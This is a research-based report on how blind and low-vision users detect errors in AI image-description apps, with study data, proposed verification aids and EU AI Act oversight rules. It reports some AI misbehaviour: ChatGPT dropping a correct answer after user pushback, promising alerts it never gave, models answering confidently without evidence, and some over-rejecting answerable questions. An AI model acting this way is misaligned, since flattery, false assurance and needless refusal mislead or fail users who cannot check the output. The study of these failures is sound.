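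Checking a description against **background knowledge** takes just as little effort. When Be My AI listed brands of tequila in a bar that one participant knew well, the participant knew that the bar didn't sell them. But judging a claim by its plausibility can mislead. A school employee doubted a description of a vending machine in the staff room because they had never come across one in a staff room before, but a colleague confirmed that it was there. Seeing AI gave one user a plausible but wrong due date for some paperwork, reading "10/01" as October 1 when it meant January 10.

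**Retaking the photograph** gives the model new evidence, so it is a better check than asking again about the same picture. If the first photo cut off half the label, a second one may produce a different answer, and the user then knows something is wrong. Retaking helps less when the model guesses from what such a product normally contains, because it may make the same guess again. It also takes time, and users often don't know what to change. Seeing AI announces which edges of a page are visible, but users have to guess which way to move the phone and how far.

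**A second app** can also reveal an error without showing what is correct. When one participant photographed a room with two apps, they identified the same object as a clock and a hat. Agreement between apps is weaker evidence when they run on similar models, as they may. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class. Even unrelated models can make the same mistake if they receive the same blurry photo.

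Suppose two apps each misread one label in ten. If their errors are unrelated, they will give the same wrong answer for at most 1% of labels, and an answer they agree on will be wrong at most 1.2% of the time. If the second app repeats half of the first app's errors, they will agree on 90% of labels, but the shared answer will be wrong for 5.6% of those, so checking with the second app removes less than half of the risk.

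**Questioning the model** takes a few seconds and sometimes reveals that a claim was a guess. Adnin and Das sent their participants a stock photograph of a man with a dog and a white cane, which Be My AI described as a man with a guide dog. One participant asked it to prove that claim, and its answer showed that it had inferred the guide dog from the cane. In the Michigan study, though, when a user asked whether the "hiking pole" in a description was really a white cane, Be My AI did not correct its mistake.

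Questioning a correct answer can also lead an AI to replace it with a wrong one. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) had eight blind or low-vision people try ChatGPT with a live camera. ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, its answers from then on gave peppermint citrus as the scent on the label.

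**Asking a sighted person** settles the most questions but has the most drawbacks. Someone has to be available, and the user has to let them see the item. A professional service such as Aira, which connects users to trained interpreters, costs about $65 a month according to Chang and colleagues. Volunteers are free but not always available. Many users therefore save this check for things that matter, or ask in passing. One of the Michigan participants asks the driver who picks her up to confirm the colour of her shirt.

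Occasionally, people can test a claim by acting on it. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, so that family could call in an emergency, then dialled the number to see if the phone rang. The call went to the school counsellor instead. This is a strong check because the telephone system doesn't depend on the photograph, but few descriptions can be tested this way.

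In the stock photograph of the man and his dog, Be My AI identified the dog as a Rottweiler, which made several participants suspicious because Rottweilers are rarely guide dogs. It also said the man held the cane in his left hand and the leash in his right, when they were the other way round. Users can't catch that error by touch or from knowing about guide dogs, and a new photo of the same screen would show the same scene, so they would need someone who can see the picture to correct it.

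Even a sighted person cannot confirm the answers to some questions, such as whether a dog looks happy or a room feels cosy. Be My AI often ends a description with an impression of this kind. Some of the users Xie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed these impressions, while others wanted only the facts. Several preferred a sighted person's opinion for fashion advice, although two sighted people may well disagree about whether a tie goes with a shirt.

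### Deciding whether to check

Nobody has the time to check everything. From their 19 interviews, Adnin and Das identify four factors that people weigh when they decide:

- **Context:** whether they need the information for themselves, for work or for something they will publish.
- **Stakes:** what could happen if the description is wrong.
- **Verifiability:** whether they have a practical way to check it.
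- **Believability:** whether it fits what they know and expect.

These factors correspond closely to the quantities in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. Stakes are the loss, verifiability covers both the detection rate and the effort of checking, and believability is the user's estimate of the error probability. Context affects all of them.

The rule also implies that an error must be more serious before checking is worthwhile for a blind user. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a sighted person who spends 12 seconds looking and catches 70% of errors should look whenever acting on an error would waste more than about six minutes. If a blind user needs three minutes to reach a volunteer who catches 95% of errors, the call is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than about an hour. Even blind users who apply the rule perfectly will therefore accept many errors that a sighted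 person would have good reason to catch.

Users rarely check the descriptions they get. Hong and Kacorri interviewed 12 blind and low-vision people about 20 cases of app use, counting each person's use of each app as one case. In nine of these cases, the person never verified the output. One participant said, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 people, more than half of whom rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

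The stakes seem to be a fairly good guide to whether users will rely on AI descriptions. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) were happy with short answers about everyday items, but for medication, some asked a sighted person instead of relying on AI.

Believability is a poorer guide, because the most dangerous errors sound right. It can also mislead people about a whole app. Some of Adnin and Das's interviewees were sceptical of chatbots in general but trusted Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were so detailed, although more detail also means more chances for error.

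This kind of trust predates multimodal models. Hong and Kacorri cite a 2017 study by MacLeod and colleagues, in which blind people trusted automatic captions of social media pictures even when the captions were wrong or made no sense. If a caption didn't fit the context, people tended to imagine details that would explain the mismatch, so a mismatch helps people notice an error only if they are willing to doubt the caption.

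Users now know more about hallucinations, but many still look for the cause of errors outside the model. When Be My AI got something wrong, everyone Adnin and Das interviewed first suspected a poor photo or an object that was hard to make out. That guess is often reasonable, but it can keep people from learning where the model is weak. What they do learn may become outdated because the tools' abilities keep changing, as Tang et al. (2025) observe in *Everyday Uncertainty*.

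### A hands-on test with household products

Interviews cover only the errors that people noticed. To find out how many errors people miss, Hong and Kacorri sent 15 products, a phone and camera glasses to the homes of the same 12 people. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light, and four were legally blind with some remaining sight.

1. The experimenter read out the list of products, which included pairs such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke.
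2. The participant picked a product at random and photographed it with an app built for the study.
3. The app announced a name or, if its confidence was too low, "Don't know", in which case the participant took another photo.
4. The participant judged whether the name was right and how certain they were.
5. After all 15 products, they went through the set again in a different order.

The table shows the average number of names per participant.

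| | Name was right | Name was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| Participant rejected it | 0.8 | 3.2 |

On average, each participant detected 49% of the wrong names. Their checking was still useful, because about 23% of all the names were wrong, compared with 14% of the names they accepted, and they rejected few correct ones.

Participants were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct names they accepted and about 84% of the wrong ones, so their confidence barely helped distinguish the two. Most also said that spotting errors hadn't been difficult. This casts doubt on surveys that ask users how often an app makes mistakes, because people who miss half of the errors will think the app is more accurate than it is.

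Participants didn't improve with practice either. The detection rate was 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the average time per decision fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds. Nobody told participants which names had been wrong, so they had little to learn from.

The errors participants caught usually involved a difference they could feel or a contradiction. Chicken broth moves in its container in a way that diced tomatoes don't, but Coca-Cola and Diet Coke feel the same. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app identified a second can of sparkling water as apricot, because the list contained one apricot and one mango.

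The true average could be well above or below 49%, because the study had only 12 participants and their individual rates varied widely. People at home may do better because they know what they bought, or worse because they don't have a list of 15 possible answers and aren't expecting mistakes. The app was much simpler than current ones and gave only a name, so the study can't show how many errors people find in a paragraph from a multimodal model.

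### Photographs that are blurred, rotated or badly framed

Garg and colleagues presented a larger study of product labels at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, in 2026. They first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI to describe images. About three quarters used it to identify products at least once a week, and half used remote human help that often.

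Taking photos was the main difficulty. Most people needed two or three photos per product. 48% took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and another 20% took five to nine. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they could tell why a photo wasn't good enough.

The problem that users in the survey reported most often was an accurate description that left out what they needed, such as one that identified beans but not the kind of bean. Users can easily notice these omissions because they have a question and know when the description doesn't answer it, whereas omissions in radiology reports and medical notes are hard to catch. Wrong answers are harder for users to notice, so they probably happen more often than the survey suggests.

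Some of the wrong answers people remembered were ridiculous, such as green beans described as spark plugs. Others were plausible enough to be dangerous. An app identified a can of pears as peaches. The user's husband is very allergic to peaches, and he might have eaten some if the app had mistaken peaches for pears. Another person got the wrong name for a medicine. One respondent became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

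More than half of the respondents said they leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Yet more than 45% said they would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medicine label, although several of the tools carry warnings against this.

For the second part of the study, the researchers took 1,859 product photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. They asked four models to describe each one and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right and contained no serious hallucination.

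| Photograph | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| All three defects | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All photos with a defect | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

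GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of the good photos and 25% of the poor ones. A company that tested it only on clear pictures would badly underestimate how often it fails blind users. Before the researchers narrowed the collection to products, it contained about twice as many clearly defective photos as clearly good ones. With that mix, GPT-4.1 would be correct on about 83% of the photos.

Sighted people could still identify the product in all of these photos, so the models were failing to use information that was there. The researchers left out photos in which they couldn't identify the product themselves, and the models would presumably do worse on those.

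The failures also include omissions, and the figures don't separate these from wrong answers. A user can take another photo if a model names the soup but not the flavour, but may never know if it names the wrong flavour. The researchers had instructed the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guessing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may describe blurred photos more accurately.

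Blind and low-vision users are the least able to judge a photo, and they take many of the photos that models misread. A sighted user who gets a strange answer can see that the label is out of focus, but a blind user hears a description of the same length and tone as usual unless the app warns them. Several apps give such warnings, but users complained that the warnings came after they had taken the photo and didn't explain how to fix it.

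### Answers that assume the user can see

A model can also ask blind users to do the visual check they needed help with. In the live video study by Chang and colleagues, a woman who has been blind since birth asked for the ingredients on two jars of seasoning. ChatGPT listed what such products usually contain, then asked whether she could read the ingredients on the label. It also advised people to look for signs or ask someone nearby. Participants told it that they were blind, but it mostly failed to adapt.

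The problem extends beyond cameras to chatbots that blind people ask for help with their computers. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that chatbots told blind users to click a green button or look at a screenshot, even after the users had mentioned that they were blind. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that the heatmaps some systems offer as explanations are also useless to blind people.

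Such answers are frustrating, but users can tell that they are useless. ChatGPT's silence was more misleading. One man said he would rotate a jar and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, but it responded only when someone spoke to it, so it said nothing while he turned the jar all the way round. That mistake wastes only a minute, but another participant asked for a warning about obstacles in her path, and someone who expects such a warning could take silence to mean that the way is clear.

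The system that Chang and colleagues tested came out in December 2024, and later versions may behave differently. A developer can easily test a later version by asking it for an alert when an object appears, showing the object to the camera and counting how often the alert comes.

Some blind people use these apps as a mirror, and some find the descriptions of their faces upsetting. A sighted person can look in a mirror and disagree with an unkind description, but someone who has never seen their own face has no impression of it to compare with the description. They can ask a friend for a second opinion, but the friend may be kind rather than accurate.

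Such a description may include judgments as well as observations. One woman in the study by Xie and colleagues objected that Be My AI had called someone old because of her grey hair, and wanted it to mention only the hair. A description of the hair is easier to check with another person, and it lets the user judge the age.

### Independence and who bears the errors

Without these apps, blind and low-vision people would often have to wait for help, ask a stranger or go without the information. Relying on other people has drawbacks even when they are willing to help. More than half of the people in the survey by Garg and colleagues said they would mostly use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, and many mentioned the embarrassment of discussing private matters with a person.

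The apps can also mention details that sighted people don't think to describe. One woman told Xie and colleagues how much she enjoyed learning from a photograph that her friend was East Asian. Almost everyone Adnin and Das interviewed found Be My AI's descriptions richer than the sentence or two they usually got from sighted people. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), which surveyed 1,070 AI users with disabilities, describes turning pictures into text as one of the areas where AI may help most.

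These users can be told that apps make mistakes. The Michigan participants advised beginners to play with the apps, learn their weaknesses and avoid testing them on anything that could cause harm. Some, including one who said "Either it's working or it's not working," didn't want explanations of errors.

The argument against this arrangement is that it leaves the hardest part of the work, checking the AI's output, to the people least able to do it. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people who used AI tools. One participant caught an error in a measurement, but only because they already knew enough about the subject. The system gave no indication that the measurement might be wrong. The researchers point out that people usually turn to an app because they lack such knowledge, so they are least likely to have it when they most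 need it to catch errors.

Replacing a person with an app also removes some informal safeguards. A relative reading a label can say that the print is too small to read with certainty, and can look again if asked. An app's wrong answers may sound as confident as its right ones, and nobody feels responsible for them the way a relative would.

Like earlier participants, the people Dey and colleagues interviewed used AI for small, frequent requests and went back to people for financial, medical and navigation questions. This division is sensible and gives users much of the independence they value at little risk. A description of a holiday photo that gets the colour of a jacket wrong still helps the user more than it harms them.

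The weakness is that users have to know in advance which questions are risky. Asking which fruit is in a can seems minor, but it becomes a medical question if someone in the household has an allergy. Users can't solve this by checking more, because asking a volunteer about every can would take away most of the independence the app provides. Developers can do more, by testing the app on blind people's own photographs and reporting wrong answers separately from missing ones. The app can also warn the user or decline to answer when it can't read the label. Garg and colleagues' respondents mostly asked for accurate and specific descriptions, especially for medicine.

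## Aids for people who cannot see the picture

Blind users can sometimes check an app's description by touching the object or asking someone, but they can't touch what a social media picture shows, and help isn't always available. Researchers have therefore built aids that software could offer, which compare several descriptions, score the model's explanation, or get the model to decline to answer when the picture doesn't show enough.

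An aid can either provide new evidence about the picture or only report the model's confidence. Reporting confidence helps if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong, but it can't expose errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Comparing several descriptions

Some blind users already run the same photo through two apps and look for contradictions. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that does this for them:

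1. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each describe the picture three times, which gives nine descriptions.
2. A fourth model splits the descriptions into single facts and groups the facts that concern the same thing.
3. The tool merges the groups into one description, joins conflicting facts with "or", and can show how many descriptions support each version.
4. It also writes a short summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

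Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, tried the tool on nine difficult pictures. These included a map and poor photographs, and some involved questions of taste, such as whether a room looked good. Participants had four minutes per picture to point out unreliable claims, meaning ones that were probably false, that nobody could confirm from the picture, or that were only opinions. Each person was given three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and summary.

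| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims called unreliable, per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly identified, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly called false or speculative, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Judged reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People found about five times as many problems with the merged version as with a single description, and most of their objections were justified. But nine descriptions contain more false statements than one, so there was more to find. The researchers did not count all the errors in each version, so the detection rate is unknown. Lower trust is not an improvement in itself, and they did not test whether trust fell most where the descriptions were worst.

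The single description gave people little basis for judging its accuracy, and more than half of their objections were about missing detail. One participant thought the description of a chart was very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although that chart was among the pictures that produced the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions, about 95% of their objections came from noticing an inconsistency.

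Inconsistency can also make people doubt a correct claim. One participant distrusted a true statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. The other descriptions covered different countries. A detail that appears in only one description may even be the most useful one. For a photo of a dragonfly, one model's description included the detail that the insect was out of focus. A participant who often posts pictures online said he would have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

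People can't ask about a feature if they don't know it exists. *Beyond Being Accurate* describes ten blind and low-vision people who questioned a sighted helper about a 3D computer model and rebuilt it in clay. The answers gave them a general impression of the object but not enough detail to specify changes to it. Extra descriptions could help by mentioning features that the first one left out.

A disagreement between models can also show the user what to check. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues said that if two models disagree about whether a medicine bottle is square or round, he can pick it up and find out. This works only for details that the user can judge. Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues report in *Trying to Piece It Together* (2025) that most of the blind people they consulted found colours, sizes and distances little help in catching a privacy filter's mistakes, and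 preferred object names, logos and text.

Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Most found the list of nine versions too much to process, since a screen reader reads it from start to finish and the listener has to remember each one.

### Errors that the models share

As with two apps, comparing descriptions can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Suppose three models describe the same 1,000 details and each gets 100 wrong. On 40 of the 1,000 details, something such as glare on a label misleads all three in the same way. Each model's other 60 errors are on details that the other two get right.

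The models then disagree on 3 × 60 = 180 details and agree on 820. Of those 820, 40 (4.9%) are wrong. Trusting only the details they agree on roughly halves the error rate from 10%, but the user still accepts 40 errors. More models won't help with these if the glare misleads them too.

Like glare, shared expectations can lead several models to make the same mistake. For example, if the stabiliser has been erased from a photograph of an aircraft, the models may still agree that it is there.

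Running one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In an example of the tool's output, GPT-4o described a coffee table's top as marble all three times, while Claude described it as glass all three times. At least one model was wrong every time, and a user who had only that model would have heard the same wrong description three times.

Rewording the question can reveal some of this uncertainty. When someone asked Gemini whether the clothes in a picture matched, it said they didn't really match. When asked whether they went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination. The change shows that the first answer was unreliable, but it doesn't show which answer is better.

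### Scoring the model's explanation

An app could ask the model to explain its answer and then test the explanation, instead of comparing answers. Leaving users to judge the explanation unaided is risky, because a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for radiologists. *Believing without Seeing* proposes two scores to help users judge explanations.

The first, visual fidelity, measures whether the details in the explanation are really in the picture:

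1. A language model turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A multimodal model, the checker, looks at the picture and answers each question.
3. The score is the share of questions to which it answers "yes".

visual fidelity = details confirmed ÷ details checked

The other score, contrastiveness, measures how far the explanation rules out other answers:

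1. The software hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that the wording can't give the choice away.
2. A language model turns the question and each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo shows noon."
3. Another model estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the explanation supports each statement.

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all possible answers

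In the researchers' main example, the question is what time of day a photo shows, with the options morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The correct answer is "afternoon", but the model answers "noon" and explains that there is a clock on the building and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its highest point.

Half of the details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The building does have a clock, but the claim about the sun is wrong. The explanation's support is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, with dawn adding too little to matter. Contrastiveness is therefore

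0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57

The score is low because a clock and a bright sky fit the afternoon nearly as well as noon. The explanation omits the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.285, so an app could show the user a confidence of about 29%.

Contrastiveness is seriously limited because the software calculates it from text alone. A model that invents a clock showing twelve would get a high score for "noon". The score also requires a list of possible answers. For open questions, the researchers showed GPT-4o the correct answer and had it make up plausible wrong ones, but a real app wouldn't have the correct answer.

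### Judging answers without the image

To test whether the scores help people, the researchers showed participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. The participants were online workers in the United States, native English speakers with at least a university degree. The researchers did not recruit blind people. Each of the 30 people in a group judged ten answers, five right and five wrong, and could also choose "unsure". Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct judgment and lost ten cents of it for each wrong one.

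The table shows the results for a set of everyday photographs. One group saw a random number presented as the AI's confidence. The second row is derived from the study's published percentages.

| | Explanation only | With a random score | With the two scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers believed | 60.7% | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 29% | 33% | 46% |
| Right answers rejected | 14.0% | 18.0% | 8.7% |
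| Correct judgments, leaving out "unsure" | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% |

The real scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. But the random score also reduced belief in wrong answers, by ten points, so much of the improvement may be caution that any number would have caused. With the random score, people also rejected more right answers and their accuracy hardly changed, while the real scores helped them identify which answers to reject.

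Participants reacted similarly however the number was labeled. For visual fidelity, words worked better than a number. When people saw up to two details that the checker had confirmed and up to two that it had not, they believed 45.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 58.7% when they saw only the score. A user who learns which detail failed can consider whether it matters, or ask someone about that detail alone.

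The participants judged answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and half of the answers were wrong. Blind users with a better model would get fewer wrong answers, and they would also know more than the participants did about the things they had photographed.

### Where the scores fail

The scores did not separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on photographs taken by blind people. Average visual fidelity was 0.024 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The product of the two scores was 0.082 lower for right answers. This failure matters more than the success with LLaVA because GPT-4o is closer to the models that blind people's apps were using at the time.

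The researchers blame the answer key, which accepted "tall buildings" for one picture but not "downtown Toronto". An expert reviewed 20 of the GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had visual fidelity scores above 0.9, and found that 12 were valid. The answer key therefore explains part of the problem, but the other eight answers were wrong despite their high scores. Recalculating the results with a corrected key would show whether the scores work for GPT-4o at all.

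The checker is also a model and can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the main experiments, GPT-4o checked its own explanations. Experts judged 95% of the checker's answers correct in a sample of 210 questions, but the wrong answers could be the ones that matter most.

Using a separate model as the checker had mixed results. On GPT-4o's explanations of blind people's photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored right answers an average of 0.104 higher than wrong ones, while Gemma-3n-E4B scored them 0.048 lower. Qwen was also the best of the three checkers on its own explanations, so its success on GPT-4o's doesn't show that a separate model is better.

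A simpler signal is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For LLaVA on the everyday photographs, this probability was on average 0.252 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while the product of the two scores was 0.320 higher. On harder exam questions, the gaps were only 0.055 and 0.090. Using the two scores therefore helps, but not by much in these cases. For many commercial models, the answer probabilities aren't available.

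### Models that decline to answer

A model could also spare users the checking by declining to answer when the picture doesn't contain the needed information. In an interview with Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen says this ability is at least as important for an assistive tool as answering correctly. Users who are warned in time can take another photo or ask someone else.

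*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of seven models on 882 questions about 98 videos of household objects, filmed by blind and low-vision people. A third of the questions were about an object's appearance, a third about its position, and a third about things the video did not show. The models scored 56% to 78% on the questions about appearance and 8% to 18% on those about things not shown. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video didn't show enough to tell.

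LLaVA-Video scored highest on appearance but lowest on the unanswerable questions, so good descriptions don't show that a model will say when it lacks the information to answer. Some of the failures may be less serious than the scores suggest, because the question writers' instructions gave "Is there an X in the image?" as an example of an unanswerable question. If the object isn't there, "no" is a reasonable reply, but the answer key required the model to say that there was not enough information.

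Telling the models they could reply "Not enough information" improved their scores on these questions, but most still got no more than half right. Two improved a great deal but also started declining questions they could have answered.

Newer models have the same problem. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. The models first received only the photo and the question. In a separate test, they judged whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the photo.

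| | Unanswerable questions declined without a prompt | Unanswerable questions recognised when asked | Answerable questions wrongly rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

An app could therefore have the model check whether the picture is good enough before answering. Suppose a blind user asks 1,000 questions, 200 of them unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini would answer 176 of those 200 without the check and 21 with it, but the check would also make it reject 79 of the 800 answerable questions. That is probably worthwhile, since taking another photo is usually less trouble than acting on an invented answer. With the check, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would answer only three of the unanswerable questions, but it would also reject 493 of the answerable ones.

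Smaller open models also seem to detect that a photo is inadequate before they answer. He and Chen could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about nine times in ten using the internal state of a small Qwen model, even though the model usually answered both. They suspect that ordinary training rewards answers too heavily. After they trained the model to begin its response with "answerable" or "unanswerable", it declined 86% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13%, and still answered 87% of the answerable ones.

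Language models wrote and screened these questions, and a human reviewer confirmed 93 of 100. In most of the unanswerable ones, the relevant detail was too small or hidden, and fewer than one in ten asked about something absent from the picture. The results may therefore not apply to a model that confidently reports a part that isn't there.

Whether a model declines can also depend on things that users would never think of:

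- **The kind of question.** With no image at all, Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 questions about position but only 21 of 700 about the number of objects, according to *OneScene-Bench* (2026). Three other models declined none.
- **The wording of the option.** In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a small Qwen model had to answer questions about scenes in thick fog. It declined 85% of them when the option was to state that the image was too unclear, but only 53% when the option was "I don't know". Another small model chose the first option for 96% of clear images.

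A user therefore can't treat an answer as evidence that the picture was good enough. Refusals aren't dependable either. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on questions about partly hidden objects, and no model scored above 55% on both the share of unanswerable questions it declined and the share of its refusals that were justified.

### Exploring a picture by touch

Touch exploration lets blind users examine a picture piece by piece. With ImageExplorer, they move a finger across the picture on a touchscreen and hear what the software found at each spot. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports that blind participants who explored pictures this way became more sceptical of AI errors than people who only read captions.

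Exploring a picture's layout by touch can reveal contradictions that are not apparent from the caption alone. If a caption describes a man holding a dog's lead but the dog is at the far side of the picture, the user has a reason to doubt the caption. This added scepticism is useful only if users direct it mainly at false claims. The labels and positions also come from software, so touching the screen does not check them against the real object. If the software mistakes a white cane for a hiking pole, the user will be told it is a hiking pole each time they touch it.

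A 3D print of a computer model offers firmer evidence because the printer works from the shape stored in the file. The user can feel a hole that a description left out. Most photographs don't store an object's 3D shape.

### Which aids add independent evidence

None of these aids fully replaces looking at the picture, and some add no new evidence about it. Repeated runs, contrastiveness and declining to answer mainly show how settled the model's answer is. A second model gives a separate reading, whether it writes its own description or checks the details in an explanation, but this reading is only partly independent because both models use the same photo and may share biases. Only touching the object or asking a sighted person avoids relying on a model.

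Aids that don't involve another person are most useful for deciding when to ask one. In the example with three models, a user who calls a volunteer only about the 180 details on which the models disagree would need nine hours at three minutes per call, instead of 50 hours for all 1,000. If the volunteer is always right, this corrects 60 of the 100 errors in any one model's description. The 40 errors that all three models make remain, so agreement between models is not a good enough reason to skip the call when the question is about a medicine or an allergy.

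## Laws and rulings that require human confirmation

Blind users can decide whether to check a description, but laws, court rulings and legal settlements require some machine claims to be checked before anyone acts on them. The European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer when software identifies someone from a distance. A federal judge's ruling in Kentucky and a settlement in Detroit instead require police to have evidence other than a software match.

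### The European duty of oversight

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control, education and employment. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the person in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
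- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The second item, which mentions automation bias, depends on the doubtful assumption that people who know about this tendency can resist it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that the computer aid made mistakes, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Teaching people to interpret the output seems more promising. An officer who learns that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance of being correct has a reason to look for other evidence.

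AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a more practical measure in a non-binding guide. Systems would have a "forced error" mode to test whether users trust them too readily. Unlike Axon's planted squirrels, the errors would have to be as plausible as the system's real ones.

### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face.

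The two-person requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exemption needs a basis in law. But the exemption covers settings where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty or their right to stay in a country. It does not cover a shop that compares customers with a watchlist.

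Article 26 still limits exempt police forces. When they use software to identify someone from recorded footage, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on that person based on the software's output alone. This limit is closer to the American requirement for other evidence than to the two-person rule.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

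Systems already on the market have longer to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and AI components of the EU's large shared databases by the end of that year. A face recognition system that a police force already uses could therefore be exempt from the two-person rule until 2030, unless its design changes significantly.

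### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, but if they err on the same cases, the second review catches nothing more and they still miss 30%.

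Two reviewers who never confer can still make the same mistakes, because some pairs of faces are hard for almost everyone to tell apart. Suppose there are 1,000 false matches, of which 600 are easy to reject and 400 are close lookalikes. If each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the lookalikes, each misses 60 + 240 = 300, or 30% overall. Even if they judge every pair independently, both will miss 6 of the easy ones and 144 of the lookalikes, or 15% of the total. Searches of large galleries tend to produce lookalikes, so the 9% figure is probably too optimistic for police work.

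The overlap grows if the second reviewer knows the first one's decision, since an earlier verdict can shift people's judgment, as Howard and colleagues found.

The Act does little to prevent this. Its recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, automatically logging the two verifications could be sufficient. An officer who runs a search and a colleague who glances at the result and agrees might satisfy the rule. AESIA tells organisations to have a procedure for separate verification, but its advice on biometric systems doesn't explain how to keep one reviewer from influencing the other.

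The second check adds little unless "separately" means at least that the second reviewer sees the original images without the first reviewer's verdict or the similarity score, and records an answer before the two discuss the case. A "no" from either reviewer must also be enough to stop any action. Ideally, the second reviewer would see several similar faces and could answer "none of these", because anyone shown a single pair can guess that the software matched it.

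These precautions stop one reviewer from influencing the other, but some faces will still be hard for both to match. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, the pair will reject 19%.

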